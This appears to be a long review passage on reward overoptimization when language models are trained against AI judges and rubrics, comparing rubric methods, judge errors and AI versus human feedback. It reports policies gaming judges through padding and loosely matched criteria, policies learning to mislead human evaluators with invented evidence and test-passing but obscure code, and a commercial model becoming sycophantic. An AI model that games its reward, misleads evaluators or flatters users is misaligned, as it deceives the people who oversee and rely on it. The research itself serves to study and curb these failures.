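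Newer frontier models appear in this research mainly as reference judges. For *Eat Your Precision* (2026), researchers looked for a smaller model whose judgments matched the majority verdicts of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had an average correlation of 0.71 with the majority, and used it as the critic in all their training runs. This choice, too, was based on agreement over fixed answers that a policy gave before training. The same model accepted a lone opening brace in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

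## Do written criteria prevent overoptimization?

Written criteria don't prevent overoptimization, though they make a judge's score easier to inspect. A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria. It can also exploit gaps in the criteria, even when the judge applies them correctly.

Developers who use rubrics hope that many specific questions will be harder to game than one general question. A judge that gives one overall score can reward a confident tone without anyone noticing. Checking only whether an answer gives the right age range leaves less room for such errors, and developers can see which criteria the policy has learned to meet. Liu and colleagues gave a judge a rubric for each prompt, and the judge was still exploitable, but it returned a single overall score.

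### Scoring an answer

Suppose a user asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation caused by a pull on the arm. The policy answers: "It is most common between the ages of 1 and 4, and becomes rarer after 5." Here is how a judge might mark this answer on four criteria, simplified from a rubric in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), with invented weights:

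| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| States that the peak is between ages 2 and 3 | 2 | No | 0 |
| Explains that the risk falls as the ligament strengthens | 2 | No | 0 |
| Gives unrelated treatment advice | −1 | No | 1 |

A negative weight marks something to avoid, and the answer earns those points by avoiding it. The reward is still the share of available points earned:

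$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

As before, $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, and $g_k$ is the judge's mark, 1 for met and 0 for not met. This answer earns 6 of 10 points, a reward of 0.6. Adding the correct peak age would raise the reward to 0.8. Adding the false claim that a calcium deficiency causes the injury would not lower the reward, because no criterion covers it.

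The original rubric has 16 criteria for this one-line question. It requires a brief, direct answer, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that follows it closely will write far more than a parent needs.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured both kinds of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy separately on medical and science questions, using a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a stronger judge (gpt-oss-120b) in another for each domain. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics as a reference. Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical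 criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. Because the rate counts only new credits, it measures what the policy is currently learning and leaves out errors that were there from the start.

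| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge eventually gave about two thirds of its new credits in medicine for criteria that no panel model marked as met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with exploitation rates that started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A more capable policy made little difference to the exploitation rate, at least with this judge.

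HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, gives a separate measure of the damage. The policy trained against the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The last 250 steps of training against the weaker judge, more than half of the run, therefore erased about a fifth of the policy's gain, but the policy still finished better than it started.

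The panel can also be wrong, so some of the credits it rejected in the stronger judge's runs may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judges and the panel models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The stronger judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, while the weaker judge did worse.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. In the table, the second example comes from *MetaRubric*, and the other two are illustrations based on the elbow rubric:

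| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | State that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7 | States only that it is less common after 5 |
| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Ask where the patient lives | Notes that guidelines differ between regions |
| Accepting a loose match | 29% | Explain that the ligament strengthens with age | Explains that older children have stronger muscles |

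The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking criteria, not the weaknesses of a particular model. However, a language model sorted the errors using one-sentence descriptions that left out the subject matter, which may have made the mixes look more alike than they were.

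*MetaRubric* shows that a judge may need little evidence to decide that an answer meets a criterion. In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to remove everything that satisfied a particular criterion, while keeping the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 70%. Clearer wording may help, because "asks for the patient's location" is harder to satisfy by accident than "considers the patient's location".

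### When the rubric leaves something out

To separate the rubric's gaps from the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained against the stronger judge with its starting policy. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

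| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger judge made the decline smaller. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and by 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the stronger judge and by 1.65 with the weaker one.

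The rubrics mostly reward more content. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the judge to verify correctness or rule something out carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of verification criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers to a given prompt that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

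The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of errors would get a lower rating. Under the instructions, the panel also had to rank a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it made the panel more likely to judge against the longer answers.

Other evidence suggests that missing penalties are a problem. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, collected 12,147 pairs of answers in which a judge working without the rubric preferred the answer with the lower rubric score. In a third of the cases, the higher-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. One such answer, a report on entering a new market, treated the whole market as the firm's own revenue and still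 scored 0.68, while the better report scored 0.32. Loosely worded criteria accounted for 29% of cases, and rubrics that were wrong or too rigid accounted for 14%. At most 1% occurred because the rubric didn't ask for some useful content, so simply making rubrics longer is unlikely to help much.

### When easy points replace important ones

A rubric can contain the right criteria and still reward bad answers because of how it adds up the points. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever". Recognizing an emergency might be worth 5 points, and five routine reminders 1 point each. An answer that misses the emergency but includes all the reminders then earns as much as one that recognizes the emergency and includes no reminders.

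*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this explanation on medical questions with a 4B Qwen3 policy. It measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. The second set asks, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, with no analysis, raised its reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training then gave these results:

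| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that cancel credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers were almost as inappropriate as long ones, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria helped because an answer no longer earns an easy point if it misses the important one grouped with it. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give a single overall score helped just as much. In medicine, then, marking each criterion separately made the reward easier to game, even though it was supposed to make rubrics safer.

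None of these changes brought appropriateness back to its starting level. Points still add up across groups, so the policy can still earn more by adding material. In science, regrouping or rescoring the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

The effect varied by domain, though. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In writing, judges given no rubric also almost always preferred the trained policy. The study doesn't explain why writing improved.

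### A stopping signal from the policy itself

The exploitation rate is expensive to track because three frontier models must mark every criterion at each check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each check, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

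$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \frac{\ln P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \ln P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

If the average token has a log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that what the policy writes without the rubric is more like what it would write with it.

The measure depends on the quality of the answers written with the rubric, and the panel rated those answers as good. In medicine, even the starting policy scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, while the policy trained against the weaker judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

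In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas with the weaker judge the training score kept rising almost to the end. The gap peaked exactly at the panel's best checkpoint for the 14B policy and 75 steps before it for the 32B policy. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Stopping at the training score's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so even a poor choice of checkpoint made little difference to the panel's score.

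The gap measures progress toward answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy.

### Hiding some criteria at each step

Rubric Dropout is meant to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

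Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policies' answers on two benchmarks with their own rubrics: a hard subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it kept rising to 72%. These are Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, in percent:

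| Policy and domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. By step 600, the 8B science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar in both cases, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout.

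The gains in medicine are also uncertain, since nearly every setting had only one run. A second 4B medical run with 50% dropout scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the first, and was no better than the run without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

Randomly dropping criteria leaves their relative importance roughly unchanged when averaged over many steps, so it can't correct a judge's error or supply a missing criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest it works by making narrow tricks less reliable. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is dropped, while a better answer usually still scores higher on several others.

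A trick can still work if another criterion repeats the hidden one. The elbow rubric, for instance, has several overlapping criteria about the age range. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block. This raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons they report, though an earlier pair of 4B medical runs had the opposite result.

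### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called RubricArmor. An attacker model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the answer gets full marks, a separate judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

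In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics had only slightly more criteria than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria.

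They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For a 3B policy, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 15.6% to 24.3%. The unrepaired rubrics reached 18.2%, and the best rival reached 22.8%.

These results compare policies only after training, so they don't show whether repaired rubrics delay or prevent overoptimization. How well a judge picks the better answer from a fixed pair is also weak evidence about overoptimization, as the experiments with stronger judges showed.

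Dai and colleagues tested whether a repaired rubric could withstand another attack. In their system, a model writes medical tasks and rubrics, an adversary attacks each rubric, and up to two rounds of repair follow. With a 9B policy, repair cut the adversary's average lead over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. But the adversary could still beat most repaired rubrics, and after the first repair during training it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The researchers still trained on these rubrics, and adding the adversary raised the policy's score on a benchmark of clinicians' questions from 0.506 to 0.533.

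## Is overoptimization milder or worse than with reward models trained on human judgments?

No published experiment seems to directly answer whether overoptimization is milder or worse with AI critics than with human raters. Such an experiment would need to train matched policies on human and AI judgments until quality clearly peaked, then measure quality by a standard independent of both. Partial evidence suggests that AI critics make fewer random errors than human raters, so a reward model can learn the critics' preferences more accurately. But the critics' consistent errors may be just as large as those of human raters, and policies exploit both.

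### Who judges, and how the judgments reach the policy

Standard RLHF differs from training against an AI judge in two ways. Humans make the judgments instead of an AI, and the judgments train a reward model instead of scoring each answer directly:

| | Judgments train a reward model | Judgments score every answer during training |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Standard RLHF | Too slow and expensive |
| AI | RLAIF, as in Constitutional AI | Training against a judge |

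Having humans score every answer during training would be expensive. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, called a judge up to 30,720 times in a single training run. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. At that price, human judgments for a run of that size would cost more than $9,000, and Yue and Vance's study had 814 runs.

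Lee and colleagues varied the two factors separately. They first trained reward models of the same size, some on human preferences and others on AI preferences. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the starting policy 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they had no preference between the summaries, and they preferred the RLAIF policy's dialogue responses only 52% of the time.

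The researchers then used a small AI critic to label comparisons for a reward model and, separately, to score summaries directly during training. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the model trained with direct scoring 60% of the time. In these experiments, removing the reward model made more difference than replacing the human raters with AI.

Both RLAIF and RLHF policies wrote longer answers than the starting policy, which can be an early sign of overoptimization. Both still did better than the starting policy after a correction for length. The two were equal in quality after ordinary training that improved both, which doesn't rule out very different results with further training. Under Gao's formula, two policies can have the same quality at a divergence of 1 nat even if one peaks at 7 nats and the other at 20.

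### The nearest direct comparison

Dubois and colleagues wanted a substitute for human raters so that researchers could test training methods without paying for new labels each time. They collected three sets of preferences between pairs of answers from one 7B policy. The first set came from crowdworkers. The second came from 13 simulated raters, built from three OpenAI models with different prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of these choices at random. The third came from GPT-4 with a single prompt, which always gave the same verdict on a given pair.

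They trained a reward model on each set and optimized against it by reinforcement learning, by best-of-n selection, and by fine-tuning the policy on best-of-n winners. To measure quality, they counted how often judges preferred the resulting answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Source of labels | Judge of quality | Label variability | Quality as the training score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
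| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% flipped | The same raters, no flips | 0.43 | Rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Didn't fall |

Variability is the share of labels that differ from the majority of three other labels for the same pair. Dubois and colleagues suggest that variability explains much of the difference. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, which gives a policy more errors to exploit.

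They tested this explanation with best-of-n selection. When they flipped 25% of GPT-4's labels, quality seemed to peak and then decline. When they removed the flips from the 13 simulated raters, quality kept rising, even though those raters still disagreed with one another fairly often (a variability of 0.26). So the random flips caused most of the effect, rather than differences between the raters. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization.

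Dubois and colleagues warn that the result for plain GPT-4 labels leads to the "false conclusion" that training can safely go on much longer than it can. Researchers who relied on these labels would also have picked the wrong method. With GPT-4 labels, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels and human judges, reinforcement learning won 55.1% of comparisons with Davinci003, and the best of 1,024 won 50.7%.

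The choice of judges is another reason for doubt. Each set of labels came from essentially the same source as the reference judgment, so the curves measure only how badly the reward model imitated its labeler, not the labeler's own bias. If GPT-4 overrates padding, it also rates padded answers as better when it judges quality, and the curve keeps rising. The crowdworkers' curve has the same weakness.

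Human judges did check one policy trained on GPT-4 labels. The table gives the share of comparisons with Davinci003 that each policy won:

| Policy | Wins according to humans |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, simulated raters with flips | 43% |

Training on GPT-4 labels produced a real improvement, but a smaller one than training on human labels. With 805 test instructions, the five-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-4 figure comes from a single checkpoint after 30 training steps, and human judges might have seen quality fall with further training.

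The policy trained on human labels also had an advantage, because similar people supplied its labels and judged its answers. These crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and answers with lists 69% of the time. They rated the 7B policy above ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons with Davinci003. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to length, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a similar test with AI raters and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the 7B policy won 44%.

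### Random errors and consistent errors

Random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it. Suppose that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, so that A's lead is $2p-1$. Flipping a share $f$ of the labels at random changes the lead to

$$(1-2f)(2p-1)$$

If 80% of raters prefer A, its lead is 60 percentage points. Flips have this effect:

| Labels flipped | Labels for A and B | A's lead | Labels needed |
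|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% and 20% | 60 points | 1× |
| 25% | 65% and 35% | 30 points | about 4× |
| 35% | 59% and 41% | 18 points | about 11× |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Flipping 35% of the labels shrinks A's lead to 0.3 of its original size, but A is still ahead. The last column estimates how many more labels it takes to detect the lead with the same confidence when the two answers are close in quality. The increase is somewhat greater for a lead as large as this one. Collecting more labels can therefore mostly make up for random errors.

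More labels don't remove a consistent preference for padding. Suppose that raters choose the padded version of two equally good answers 62% of the time. With 100 labels, the estimated range for the true share would be about 52% to 72%, and with 10,000 it would be 61% to 63%. The reward model learns to score the padded answer about 0.5 higher, and extra labels only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

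*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that random labels reduce a reward model's accuracy slowly. With half of the training labels replaced by random ones, which amounts to flipping 25%, a reward model picked the better answer 75.7% of the time on a standard benchmark. Its accuracy was 72.2% with three quarters replaced and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced. Yet flipping 25% of the labels was enough to cause overoptimization in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. The two studies used different data and models, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts what happens in training.

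Yue and Vance compared random and consistent errors during training. Their policies, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". A judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and they set the threshold for accepting an answer. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

Some AI judges gave low scores to correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The researchers adjusted each judge's threshold so that it accepted as many answers as a check against the list of known correct answers. After training against two of the four judges, a Llama policy still refused to name 42% and 38% of these capitals that it could name before training. With the other two judges, it refused 7% and 3%. When training instead rejected answers at random at the same rate, it refused 4%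 to 5%.

Very few judgments caused this loss. The policy correctly answered only 12 questions about former states among the 750 training questions. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on those 12. On new questions, the policy later refused 5% of the former capitals when the copied judge had accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it had rejected them all.

A grader can also make the same error every time it judges a particular answer, without its errors following any pattern across answers. Repeating the judgment wouldn't remove such an error. One grader rewarded wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer, and the policies learned to exploit it. By the end, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The errors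 that spread beyond the training prompts are those tied to something a policy can recognize in any prompt or answer. For example, when a grader favored long answers, the policies also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

Graders that aren't AI can make these errors too. On one dataset, a program that checked answers against a list of accepted ones rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers because the list left out valid wordings. The Llama policy trained against it refused 70% of new questions. These experiments used only short answers, so they don't show whether errors spread the same way when policies write essays or advice.

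Human feedback has a reputation for being "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback for being "low-noise, high-bias", as Patel (2025) puts it in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. This reputation comes partly from how researchers define bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines it as any difference between the AI's preferences and human ones, and Dubois and colleagues likewise set human bias to zero. Under such a definition, human raters are unbiased even if every one of them overrates padded answers.

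Human errors can be consistent too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias people's judgments in one direction, and that raters who share those conditions share the error. AI labels also contain noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy labels in public datasets whatever their source, and notes that disagreement is greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. Randomly flipping labels at the same rate for every pair is therefore only a rough model of human disagreement.

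### How policies learn to mislead people

Policies trained on human judgments can learn to exploit the people who made those judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers.

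The researchers didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they used a reward that imitated how people check code. Human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between human evaluators.

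People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program:

| Task and reward | Change in answers people accepted | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

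Training barely made the answers more accurate, but it taught the policies to make wrong answers more convincing. On the reading questions, they invented evidence or cited it selectively, and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried. The evaluators were at least as careful as before, spending slightly more time on the programs written after training and testing them a little more thoroughly.

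Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness as the reward. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flaws in the original rewards therefore explain the misleading answers better than reinforcement learning itself does.

This experiment shows why the crowdworkers' curve in the study by Dubois and colleagues may understate overoptimization. If a policy learns to make errors that human readers don't notice, those readers will count the errors as improvements, just as AI reference judges rewarded the invented refusals described earlier. Readers with more time or expertise might notice more of these errors.

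OpenAI had a similar problem with a public product. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

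The checks before release also failed to stop it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that it behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. People's immediate approval was part of both the reward and the evidence that the model had improved.

This was an early assessment of an update that combined several changes, including to memory, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI hasn't published how quality changed during training, so it's unclear whether the model improved before it got worse. It also doesn't say whether the main reward came from humans or an AI critic. The episode shows that human approval can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't show that an AI critic would have prevented it.

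### Reasons to expect milder overoptimization

Consistency is the best-supported advantage of AI critics. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels varied far less than crowdworkers' labels, so the same number of GPT-4 labels should produce a more accurate reward model. The benefit is smaller when a judge scores answers directly, because its random errors don't become fixed in a reward model.

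AI critics can also score the policy's latest answers directly, which Lee and colleagues tried because a reward model can become outdated as the policy changes. Developers who prefer a reward model can retrain it more often with AI labels because they cost less than human ones. Dubois and colleagues paid about $6 per 1,000 comparisons for simulated raters, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. But new labels can't correct the biases of the critic that produces them.

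A third advantage is that developers can change an AI critic's instructions and relabel the data right away. Human raters also follow written instructions, but Patel notes that a round of human labeling can take weeks. If a policy starts adding reassurance to every answer, a developer can instruct the critic to stop rewarding it and collect new judgments the same day.

The critic may not follow the new instruction, though. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers then fitted a reward model with a weight for each behavior on a list, to see which behaviors Gemma's choices rewarded. Sycophancy received a positive weight. Developers can forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviors in this kind of reward model, but only for behaviors they have listed.

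### Reasons to expect worse overoptimization

An AI critic applies the same bias to every answer, whereas a group of human raters can dilute the bias of any one member. Suppose one of 16 raters chooses padded answers 90% of the time and the other 15 have no preference. The group then chooses padded answers 52.5% of the time, and a reward model learns to score them about 0.1 higher. If a single AI critic with the same 90% preference supplies all the labels, the reward model learns to score padded answers 2.2 higher.

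A group of human raters dilutes only the biases that its members don't share. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%, so the human group had little advantage on length. Some of those longer answers may have been better, though.

People also worry that a policy can query an AI critic without limit and so find its rare mistakes. A reward model trained on human judgments is open to the same problem, because it scores just as many answers. But the policy never receives a score from a human rater during RLHF training, so it can learn to fool people only through errors that the reward model has copied from them. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes people harder to exploit than the reward model, although their own policies did exploit people.

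A reward model trained on human labels also makes mistakes that no human would make. A policy may quickly learn to exploit these, but a person who reads its answers has a fair chance of spotting the problem. With a capable AI judge, overoptimization could start later but be harder to detect, because the exploits might also fool the AI models that developers use to check answers.

The most serious concern is that AI critics and policies may share blind spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes AI feedback as another model's approximation of human values, so the reward inherits that model's blind spots. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters preferred answers from the model they ran on. If the policy and the critic come from the same family, the critic may favor the policy's habits from the start.

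Using several AI critics doesn't necessarily help. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, even though the judges came from four different companies or laboratories. After training on a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strict standard, the two policies still refused questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

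But a reward that shares the policy's blind spots isn't always worse. Yue and Vance also built a reward from the policy's own answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, policies trained this way did almost as well on new questions as those trained on known answers. They refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former capitals, compared with 82% to 98% for policies trained against a strict Qwen judge.

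This reward contained every mistake the policy made consistently, but the researchers froze it before training began, so the policy couldn't raise its score by writing more persuasively. A judge from the policy's own family reads each new answer, so persuasive writing can still raise the score, as happened when Zhou trained a Qwen3 policy on its own judgments.

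## How can overoptimization be noticed and held back?

To notice overoptimization, developers need a measure of quality that they keep out of training, because the training score rises whether or not the answers improve. Several methods can delay or weaken overoptimization. Debate, in which a second model criticizes each answer before the judge scores it, has the best evidence of working with an AI judge, but that evidence comes only from mathematics.

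### Why the training score hides the problem

A judge's average score rises when the policy solves more problems, but also when it fools the judge more often. In this made-up example, a policy answers 100 math problems and gets 70 right both early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
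| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of verdicts with the truth | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The reward rises by 0.28 although the policy solves no more problems. The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the same counts for wrong answers. A value of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about correctness.

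Testing the policy on new problems doesn't help if the same judge scores them. In Kenton's runs without debate, the reward on held-out problems rose while accuracy on them fell. The gap between training and held-out rewards was smaller with the AI judge than with rewards for correct answers. The researchers don't know why, but a trick that fools the judge on any problem would have this effect.

### Four ways to check

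| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden correct answers | Tasks with known answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| A judge from another model family | A second capable judge, kept out of training | Errors that both judges make |
| People reading samples | Time, and often expertise | Convincing errors |
| An agent reading the training logs | Saved answers and scores from the whole run | Exploits that leave no visible pattern in the text |

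Checking against hidden answers gives the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of an answer. Zhou argues that a judge's verdict on an answer it has seen may be unrelated to whether the answer is correct. A developer training a policy on essays could mix in some math problems with known answers, but the policy might exploit the judge on the essays and still solve the math problems honestly.

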